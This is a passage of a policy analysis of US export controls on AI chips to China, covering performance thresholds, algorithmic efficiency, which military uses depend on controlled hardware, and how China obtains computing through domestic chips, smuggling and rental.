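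In April 2025, a letter from BIS set a limit on memory bandwidth, reportedly 1,400 GB/s. Nvidia then prepared the RTX 6000D, with a reported bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. Chinese regulators later banned imports of both that chip and the H20, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP.

A buyer with enough money can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that more than 1.3 million H20s were awaiting export to Chinese technology companies, with combined peak arithmetic performance equal to about 194,000 H100s. It also reports that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility it used to train a large model. The limit on each chip made training more expensive for Tencent but did not prevent it.

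### Number formats, packages and links

TPP is also a poor way to compare chips of different generations. It counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one, but many AI developers can't yet use 4-bit arithmetic for everything. Nvidia's B200 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 9,000 trillion 4-bit ones, so its TPP is 36,000 either way. The newer B300 does 8-bit arithmetic at the same speed but performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which raises its TPP to 54,000. A company that trains in 8 bits gains nothing from the faster 4-bit arithmetic, and in December 2025 IFP knew of no leading company that was using it to train large models. Short operations inflated MTOPS ratings in a similar way.

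The 4-bit format also helps older chips, without changing their TPP. An H20 or H100 can store a model's parameters in 4 bits and calculate with them in 8 bits. This reduces the 70-billion-parameter model from 70 GB to 35 GB and doubles the maximum speed for a single user, to 114 tokens per second on the H20 and 96 on the H100.

Larger packages raise a different problem. The B300 joins two large dies in one package and counts as one chip. Nvidia's proposed B30A, a version for China that President Trump turned down, would have had about half the B300's performance at about half the price. A buyer could get the same computing power from twice as many B30As, and IFP estimated that a training cluster built this way would cost only 20% more. Half the B300's TPP is 27,000 if one counts 4-bit operations and 18,000 if one counts 8-bit ones. The January 2026 limit of 21,000 lies between the two, so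 a number format that few developers used for training would decide which side of the limit the chip was on. (The B30A would have failed anyway, because the rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States.)

Better links between chips can matter more than either change. Nvidia's GB200 systems connect 72 chips so closely that they can work almost as one, while the H200 normally comes in groups of eight. Nvidia advertised the GB200 as up to 30 times faster than the H200 at running models, although its TPP is only about 2.5 times as high. IFP took that claim apart:

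1. Nvidia ran the newer chip in 4 bits and the older one in 8, which accounts for a factor of 2.
2. It tested the H200s with poor links between groups, which accounts for about 3.5.
3. The H200 is cheaper, and allowing for the price takes off another 2.5.

Together these come to about 18, which leaves the GB200 ahead by 1.7 times for the same money. This probably understates the GB200's lead, because it assumes links between H200s that Nvidia no longer appears to sell. Industry experts told IFP that without those links, the newer chips would be 2.5 to 5 times better value for typical large models. A chip's TPP is the same with or without the links, and since 2023 the criteria for AI chips have set no general limit on interconnect. The 2022 limit measured only how much data the links could carry. Ma and Patterson argue that in decode, where chips exchange many small messages, the delay before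 each message arrives matters more than that capacity.

### Training the same model with less computing

In December 2024 DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using 2.79 million chip-hours. It put the cost at $5.6 million in chip rental, which covers the final training run but not the earlier research and experiments or the purchase of the chips. V3 was roughly as capable as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier after using 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s, about eleven times as many. A large part of the saving came from V3's design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

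This changes what the November 2026 limit on data centres allows. The 757 H100s allowed under the limit would need more than four and a half years to train Llama 3.1 405B but only about five months to train DeepSeek V3, based on the chip-hours that Meta and DeepSeek reported.

One pair of models is weak evidence of a trend, especially since Meta had deliberately chosen a simple design. Researchers have tried to estimate how quickly the computing needed for a given capability falls:

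- An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites, has it halving about every eight months.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability, and arrives at the figure in its title.

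The next table applies these rates to a cluster that never grows. The last column starts from a training run that would take the cluster four years with today's methods.

| Fall in computing needed each year | What the cluster's computing is worth after two years | Time until the four-year run takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 8 times as much | 45 months |
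| 10 times | 100 times as much | 20 months |
| 60 times | 3,600 times as much | 11 months |

So a fixed limit on computing loses most of its original meaning within one to four years. The range is wide because the data are poor. Epoch AI notes that developers often don't publish how much computing they used, that no estimate fully captures improvements made after the main training run, and that some models do better on benchmarks than in real use. The highest figure measures how quickly others can reach a known result, which is easier than reaching it first.

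Better data probably account for much of the improvement. One method is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. In an early case described by Epoch AI, the small model kept 97% of the larger one's capability with 3% of the training compute. A follower can use this method if it has access to the leader's models, and chip controls don't prevent that.

Other gains are harder to get without a lot of computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with older and newer methods for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The most important was the transformer,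 the design behind today's language models. If they are right, a country limited to small clusters gets much less from new methods than the headline rates suggest. But they extrapolate from tiny models to runs about 100,000 times larger, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

The cost of running models has fallen quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. Lower running costs can also make models more capable, because a model that can write more tokens can try several approaches to a problem and check its work. Its output can then serve as training data for the next model. Somala argues that limits aimed at training therefore miss a growing source of progress, and that China's efficiency multiplies what it can do with its hardware.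 In his example, a country with one-fifteenth of its rival's hardware but 30 times its efficiency could run twice as much AI. This holds only while the rival can't copy the more efficient methods, and DeepSeek has published its methods.

### Why a fixed limit can still matter

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, defend technical thresholds as imperfect but workable. They argue that the October 2023 definitions caught the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal redesign. The smuggling is good evidence that the definitions caught the chips used in training, since few people would risk prosecution for an H100 if a legal chip did the same job. The argument is much weaker for running models, because the H20 was legal to export to China until April 2025. Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia made over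 a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China.

Aarne and Petrie also answer the objection about efficiency, arguing that a better training method helps everyone who knows it, so whoever has more computing can still train the better model. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also became three times more efficient each year, a country with a fixed amount of computing could train each year's model as if it had three times as much computing as the year before. A leader whose computing grew fivefold a year could train as if it had 15 times as much, so the ratio between the two would grow fivefold each year.

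A fixed limit can therefore become less effective at keeping a particular capability from a country and more effective at keeping that country behind. If the aim is to keep the country behind, raising the threshold every time commercial chips improve, as the government did with MTOPS, would lose much of the benefit. CNAS similarly argues, in discussing H200 sales, that the American lead will widen if American computing keeps growing about threefold a year while China's imports stay fixed, although it still considers the sales harmful.

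The defence is less convincing for military uses that become dangerous at a fixed level of capability. Aarne and Petrie reply that countries with more computing can use their better models to develop countermeasures. That seems plausible for cyberattacks, where a stronger model might find and repair weaknesses before a weaker one exploits them. It is less reassuring for specialised military models that need little computing. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limitation in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, where they argue for controlling AI through hardware.

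## Which military uses depend on controlled hardware?

An export control on chips weakens an armed force only if the force could use more computing power than permitted chips can supply. Some military uses require that much, but others run on a palm-sized computer. Developing a system can also take far more computing power than running it. A model trained for months on thousands of chips may then run on a single server or even a drone.

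### Nuclear weapons, codes and vehicle design

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and turned to simulation. Its Energy Department decided that a first full simulation of a weapon in three dimensions would take a peak speed of about 100 teraflops (100 trillion 64-bit operations per second), and in 2005 it got Purple, a computer of that speed. Two Nvidia H100s have a higher combined peak speed, 134 teraflops. But Purple also had about 50 terabytes of memory, because a simulation has to keep track of every small piece of the weapon at once. Matching that memory would take more than 600 H100s, or many ordinary servers.

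China tested 45 nuclear devices before it stopped in 1996, so it has test data to check its weapons simulations against. It also builds its own scientific supercomputers. Controlled chips could speed up the simulations, but China doesn't depend on them. Total processing performance (TPP) is a poor guide to which chips would help. Nvidia's B300 has 3.4 times the TPP of the H100, but its built-in 64-bit arithmetic, which these simulations use, is roughly 50 times slower.

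In 1995 the Stanford team dismissed codebreaking as a reason for a speed limit, and it is an even weaker reason now. A chip that could test 10 billion keys per second would need 83 days to try all 2^56 keys of DES, the American standard cipher of the 1980s, and 100 such chips would need 20 hours. The usual modern cipher, AES, has at least 2^128 keys, which would take a million of these chips about a million billion years to try. Controlled hardware therefore makes little difference to this method, since old ciphers are easy to break without it and modern ones are out of reach even with it. Spies who want to read modern traffic usually steal the keys or hack the computers at either end.

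Aircraft design falls in between. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that in April one of the university's institutes bought computing services requiring at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and the flow of air or liquid. About 30 to 60 ordinary two-processor servers would provide the same 64-bit speed and memory bandwidth as 24 A100s. They would use more space and electricity, but no AI chip threshold applies to them.

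Submarine designers could use almost any amount of computing. By a standard rule of thumb, simulating every eddy around a submarine 100 metres long moving at 10 metres per second would take on the order of 10²⁰ grid points. Storing the water's velocity and pressure at each point would fill the memory of about 40 billion H100s. Engineers therefore approximate the small eddies and check the results in water tanks. A faster computer allows a finer approximation, but no particular speed suddenly makes submarine design possible, so there is no natural place to set an export threshold.

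### Small models in drones

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy treats the computing behind an AI model as a measure of how dangerous the model is. The paper traces this approach to research on large language models, which found that performance improves predictably with more parameters, data and computing. Officials can count chips much more easily than they can judge intentions, so they came to use chip counts as a substitute for identifying the danger.

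Gupta and Reddie think the rules are both too narrow and too broad, because they miss a small targeting model but cover a large harmless one. The government also never defined what it would mean to turn AI into a weapon, so it could loosen the thresholds for commercial reasons, as they think it did with the H200, without having to show that the danger had changed.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that a small model could change a war more than a far larger general-purpose model would, if it makes a cheap drone more likely to hit and destroy a tank or ship worth thousands of times as much. Their main examples are drones in Ukraine and a Chinese set of warship photographs, whereas Khlaaf and colleagues had pointed to Israel's targeting systems.

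Ukrainian forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, on Nvidia's Jetson Orin. This is a family of small computers for robots, cameras and drones. The TPP of the largest, the AGX Orin, works out as follows:

1. Nvidia advertises 275 trillion 8-bit operations per second.
2. The dense speed, which is the one that counts, is half of that, or about 138 trillion.
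3. Multiplying by the bit length gives 138 × 8, or about 1,100.

Gupta and Reddie put the Jetson's performance at about a fourteenth of an H200's, which gives nearly the same result. The AGX Orin's total processing performance (TPP) is less than a quarter of the main threshold of 4,800. It is also below 1,600, the level under which the controls don't apply to a chip, whatever its performance density. The smallest model, the Orin Nano, launched with a TPP of about 160.

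The Orin Nano is more than fast enough to recognise targets. YOLOv8-large, a widely used program for finding objects in images, has 44 million parameters and takes about 165 billion operations per image. Processing 30 images per second therefore takes about 5 trillion operations per second, a quarter of the Orin Nano's peak.

According to Bondar's study of Ukraine for CSIS, the models are small because a team in the Ukrainian Defence Ministry found that specialised models, each trained on a particular kind of footage, were much more accurate than one comprehensive model. The team's harder problem was data. In 2022 no commercial product could pick out Russian equipment in drone footage, and the ministry didn't have enough people to label the images, so volunteers and companies helped.

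BIS could not solve this by lowering the threshold. A limit of 1,100 would also cover popular gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4070, and a limit of 160 would cover recent iPhones. A complete ban doesn't work well either. The United States has effectively banned exports of advanced chips to Russia since early 2022, but according to the technology site TechSpot, investigators have found Jetson Orins in two types of Russian attack drone. The Indian outlet Mathrubhumi, citing The New York Times, says that some Russian drones with Nvidia chips reportedly select targets without a person making the final decision.

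### The warship photographs

Gupta and Reddie's second example is *Zhousidun*, a set of 608 images of American and allied warships, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers. These labels were unusual because most academic work on recognising ships labels the whole ship. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) describe finding the dataset on a public website in August 2023. Someone at ShanghaiTech University had probably posted it by accident.

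After training on the images, YOLOv8-large scored 0.93 out of 1 on the dataset's own test images, using a measure that combines finding the right objects with avoiding false alarms. The second test used images rendered from a computer model of an American destroyer at sea, showing it from many angles as a drone or satellite might see it. The score fell to 0.45. When the program marked a radar or launcher, it was right 87% of the time, but it found only 26% of the radars and launchers, and 18% from the angles typical of satellites.

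Gupta and colleagues conclude that a military would be unlikely to field a model trained on the warship dataset. They don't know who made the dataset, and think it could have been a university researcher, a navy scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress employers. Two years later, Gupta and Reddie describe it more confidently as the basis for a model "designed to identify and target" parts of warships, though there is little evidence for this stronger description.

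The example still supports the point about computing. If the program goes through the 608 images 300 times, training takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations. A gaming card doing 10 trillion useful operations per second would finish in two and a half hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 400 million times as much computing. The warship model needed better pictures, and the 2024 paper suggests that a small number of real drone images could make it a powerful detector.

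So hardware controls can't stop a country from developing a target recognition model or putting it in a drone, but they may still limit other military uses. In the Stanford team's terms, drone guidance lies far below the lower bound of what governments can control, as did most of the military applications in the 1995 data. The case for a threshold has always rested on uses above that bound, and we can't tell from a long list of uses below it whether any exist. Gupta and Reddie say they don't consider computing irrelevant.

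They also point out that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek's R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. But R1 is built on V3, which DeepSeek trained on H800 chips that complied only until BIS changed the rules in late 2023. This is better evidence that BIS wrote the first rule badly than that no rule could have worked.

### Intelligence analysis and command support

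Language models can summarise intercepted messages, translate documents and answer an officer's questions, as Claude did in the Maven system. Running one takes little hardware. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model with 70 billion parameters to read a million pages a day, at 700 tokens per page. Reading takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the job needs roughly 10²⁰ operations a day. Two H100s or ten H20s could do this at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed.

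Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes as much computing as about 175 years of this reading. But an armed force can skip the training by downloading a model whose developer has published the parameters. One such model, DeepSeek V3, fits in the memory of one server with eight H20s when stored at 8 bits per parameter.

Video takes more computing. Running YOLOv8-large on 1,000 drone feeds at once would take about nine H100s or nearly 60 H20s, with either chip at 30% of its peak speed. Bondar reports that the Ukrainian ministry keeps its most thorough automatic analysis for the most difficult footage, because the computing is expensive, and leaves clear footage to people. Controlled hardware helps because more or better chips would let the ministry analyze more footage automatically, but a force without such hardware can still do the most valuable part of the work.

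Chip controls therefore affect this kind of military AI mainly by slowing the civilian companies whose models the armed forces later adopt. McFaul and Bresnick make this argument about the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. As far as they know, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop China's best models, and many of those models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips.

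The argument seems right for future models, but it doesn't apply to those already published, which any armed force can keep and adapt. It also holds only to the extent that the controls restrict civilian companies, which have far more money and far more ways to get computing than a military research institute.

### Hacking with frontier models

Gupta and Reddie's critique is least convincing for hacking, where the most capable models have recently gained a real advantage. In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so they could secure their software before models with similar hacking skills became common. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished finding software flaws from developing exploits, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

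On exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% chance that the true lead was between 3 and 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports an improvement over earlier models, most clearly in simulated attacks that take many steps.

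The evidence on finding software flaws is more mixed. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 142% above their 2025 level, and in May the rate was 262% above it. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. One start-up reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

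Hacking takes computing both to find flaws and to develop exploits for them. How many flaws a country finds depends on its total computing, because many copies of a weaker model can search in parallel. Developing difficult exploits depends more on having the best model, which takes an enormous cluster to train. Suppose a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, about 146,000 H100s could train it in 100 days. The same job would take 980,000 H20s, close to the number Nvidia made in 2024 by the estimate Somala cites. A performance threshold for each chip makes such a project much larger and harder to hide, though still possible.

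The advantage is also temporary. If a rival reaches the same level a year later, the leader has had a year to repair its own systems or attack others. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force organisations to fix flaws much faster. As with weapons, a lead is of little use to a country that is slow to act on it. If hospitals and power companies take two years to install repairs, a one-year lead would give them little protection.

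An attacker can also use the chips without owning them. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign. The group was using an American company's model on that company's own servers, so no limit on chip exports to China would have prevented this use. Hacking with frontier models is a good reason to control large amounts of computing, but a country also has to watch who uses its models.

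### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

Procurement records show that many Chinese military buyers want American chips, although Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the PLA doesn't need them and "simply can't rely" on them. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records for the data company WireScreen. He traced a network of 374 companies, including shell companies and firms that rent out computing, and concluded that the controls caused delays and shortages but did not stop the purchases. According to The Wire China, PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of the requests were for the A100 or A800. Some of these requests may predate the main controls on the A100, which began in October 2022.

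McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July 2024, a unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.

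The four requests or purchases in the table are small compared with the 12,000,000 TPP that a foreign data centre may supply to Chinese companies without a licence. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is closely tied to the PLA, made the last three.

| Buyer and date | Chips | Total TPP | Share of 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA laboratory, May 2025 | 16 H100s | 253,312 | 2.1% |
| Cybersecurity school, January 2026 (rented) | 16 H200s | 253,312 | 2.1% |
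| University institute, April 2026 (rented) | 24 A100s | 119,808 | 1.0% |
| Management school, October 2026 | 2 H200s | 31,664 | 0.3% |

None of these buyers could train a frontier model. They could adapt existing models or run simulations, and the cybersecurity school's contracts were for adapting AI models. The H200s for the management school may have had no military purpose. Secret programmes presumably don't publish their purchases, so the largest military users could be missing from the records.

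We also can't tell from the records how much the PLA depends on American chips. Many of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick read require Chinese technology, and Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei's chips. But Costello found American chips hidden inside servers that sellers described as domestic. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) cites a November report by a US congressional commission that found Chinese AI chips still trailed Nvidia's. Huang was probably right that China could build its armed forces without Nvidia, but Nvidia's chips could still make some of the work faster or cheaper.

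Demand for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is at least as clear. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. The requests that McFaul and Bresnick describe include translation, flight path analysis, control of groups of uncrewed vehicles, and propaganda. A report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), describes a military project that in May 2026 sought to run DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on an internal network with no internet connection. A July notice specified DeepSeek for a training ground where personnel practise cyberattacks, although the committees did not identify a live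 operation that used DeepSeek.

AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found Chinese military researchers training their own systems on the output of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chip controls don't prevent this technique, which is known as distillation.

### Military uses compared

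In the following table, a chip counts as controlled hardware if it reaches the thresholds, whoever makes it. "Needs" means doing the job with lesser chips would be impractical or extremely expensive, and "helped" means the hardware makes the job faster, cheaper or better.

| Use | Computing to develop it | Computing to run it | Controlled hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic nuclear weapon | Slide rules were enough in the 1940s | Almost none | Independent |
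| Simulating modern nuclear weapons without tests | About 100 teraflops of 64-bit arithmetic and tens of terabytes of memory, plus test data | Almost none in the weapon | Helped |
| Codebreaking by trying every key | Very little | Days or weeks for old ciphers; out of reach for modern ones | Independent |
| Aircraft and submarine design | From a 1990s mainframe upwards; one recent contract asked for 24 A100s | Little, in the finished vehicle | Helped |
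| Drone guidance and target recognition | Hours on a gaming card for a small model | A Jetson board with a TPP of about 160 to 1,100 | Independent |
| Intelligence analysis and command support with a downloaded model | Little, since another organisation has trained the model | Two H100s or ten H20s to read a million pages a day | Helped |
| Hacking with an open-weight or rented model | Little, for the same reason | Grows with the number of copies; a rented model runs on its owner's chips | Helped |
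| Hacking with a country's own frontier model | On the order of 146,000 H100s for 100 days | Grows with the number of copies | Needs |

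## Can a restricted country make, buy or rent the computing anyway?

Training a frontier model for hacking might take 146,000 H100s for 100 days. By the end of 2025, after three years of American controls on AI chips, Chinese organisations had access to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 19 times as many. (The unit measures peak 8-bit speed, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half.) The chips are spread across many owners and sites, some outside China, so no one could use them all for a single job.

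The estimate comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology. It adds up four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales figures of Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation from reported cases |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and published speeds |
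| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation from known data centres, with an allowance for unknown ones |

The unit has the same faults as Total Processing Performance (TPP). The 1.5 million H20s that China bought equal only 224,000 H100s by this measure, although an H20 can outperform an H100 at running models.

A companion article in ChinaTalk estimated how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author says the estimate involves a lot of guesswork and that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to match. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speech counted 16-bit operations, which is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places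 inside China, or about 800,000 if it counted 8-bit operations.

### Chips from Chinese companies

Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three quarters of the Chinese-designed total. Alibaba has sold an estimated 470,000 chips of its own, but they average only 15% of an H100's speed.

Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. At the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure would still be only 6%.

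Memory is the main obstacle. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American controls on it took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much still depends on foreign supplies:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
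| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips would use Chinese HBM, and even that figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese maker was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source.

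Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its computing output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply would raise that figure to 11% in 2028. These forecasts depend on outside estimates of how fast the Chinese company CXMT can expand its HBM production, but the gap with Nvidia is so large that even a serious error in those estimates would not close it.

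The chips themselves are easily good enough to count as controlled hardware. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, half that of an H100 but well above the main threshold of 4,800. The Stanford team's lower bound took account of a restricted country's own machines, and by that test 4,800 is already too low. But the team was asking whether a country could get a machine of a given speed at all, whereas China has such machines but lacks large numbers of them. So a threshold below the quality of China's best chips can still limit how many chips of that quality it has.

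Manufacturing holds Huawei back too. SMIC, the Chinese foundry it relies on, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Many of the processor dies in the older Ascend 910C came from TSMC. Huawei compensates by linking more chips. Its current system connects 384 at full speed, while Nvidia's connects 72. Huawei also plans a system with 8,192 chips, but distant chips in it must share connections, so its performance will depend heavily on software, where Huawei is years behind.

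### Smuggled chips

Smugglers don't publish sales figures, so researchers start from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the trade from both ends:

1. On the export side, prosecutors and journalists have alleged that chips worth about 282,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted by the end of 2025. Epoch AI discounts this for false or failed cases, then scales it up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversions come to light. The result is 530,000.
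2. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, and adds an allowance for deals that bypass them. The result is 700,000.

Combining the two gives 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The two results are close, but each ranges from about 200,000 to 2 million. Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. That indictment alone led ChinaTalk to raise its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China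 from indirect access* (2026).

Other estimates are in the same range, but they share data and methods. CNAS (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. It based this partly on a search of Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for controlled chips. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

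Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may reflect ordinary servers or differences in record-keeping, but it makes a total in the hundreds of thousands more plausible.

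### Chips rented abroad

Renting was probably China's largest source of AI computing, and most of it was legal. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips have a combined TPP of 540 million, 45 times what the November 2026 rule lets a data centre supply to Chinese companies without a licence.

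Estimates of how much computing China rents differ. ChinaTalk's figure of about a million H100-equivalents depends heavily on a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates about 670,000. King's upper bound is the total that cloud companies around the world offer for rent, about nine million H100-equivalents, and the lower bound is the amount in deals that journalists have confirmed. American cloud companies know how much they rent to Chinese customers, but when ChinaTalk asked the four largest, none would disclose it.

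Chinese companies seem able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest models. ChinaTalk doubts that companies can do this, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but chips in training mostly exchange data with one another, so the data centre's distance from China hardly matters. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

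A government can stop rental more easily than smuggling, because a smuggled chip can't be recovered but a rented one stays with an operator who can cut off the customer. If officials refuse most licences under the November rule, China could lose more computing than smugglers have supplied. But they review applications case by case, and many Chinese customers have contracts for five to seven years.

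### The licensed H200s

Legal imports supplied China with very little computing in 2026, even though the US government had approved the export of many chips. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), records released by a House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped". The approved total is close to the ceiling of about 890,000 that CNAS had calculated from the January rule.

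Levi Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after the Chinese government began to approve imports case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

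Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number licensed. By then, Chinese import policy was restricting sales of these chips at least as much as American export policy was.

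### LineShine

China is in a much stronger position in scientific computing. In June 2026, LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 million trillion 64-bit operations per second. El Capitan, at the American nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, came second with 1.809 exaflops. LineShine was still first in November.

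LineShine uses 45,360 LX2 processors, a Chinese design with built-in circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. It has no accelerators, the separate chips, like Nvidia's, that do the bulk of the arithmetic in most of its rivals. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) notes that LineShine's builders have not said who manufactures the processors or by what process. The machine is therefore good evidence that China can design such a processor, but not that a Chinese factory can make one.

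The limit on scientific computers uses Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), the weighted sum of 64-bit speeds. LineShine's APP works out as follows:

1. Its theoretical peak is 2.736 exaflops, or 2,736,000 teraflops.
2. The LX2 has vector instructions, but the rules' definition of a vector processor requires registers that hold at least 64 numbers of 64 bits. The Arm architecture that the LX2 follows allows at most 32, so the lower weight of 0.3 applies.
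3. Multiplying 2,736,000 by 0.3 gives 820,800 weighted teraflops, about 11,700 times the limit of 70.

A single LineShine node, which has two processors, would have an APP of only 36.

TPP gives a very different picture of the same machine:

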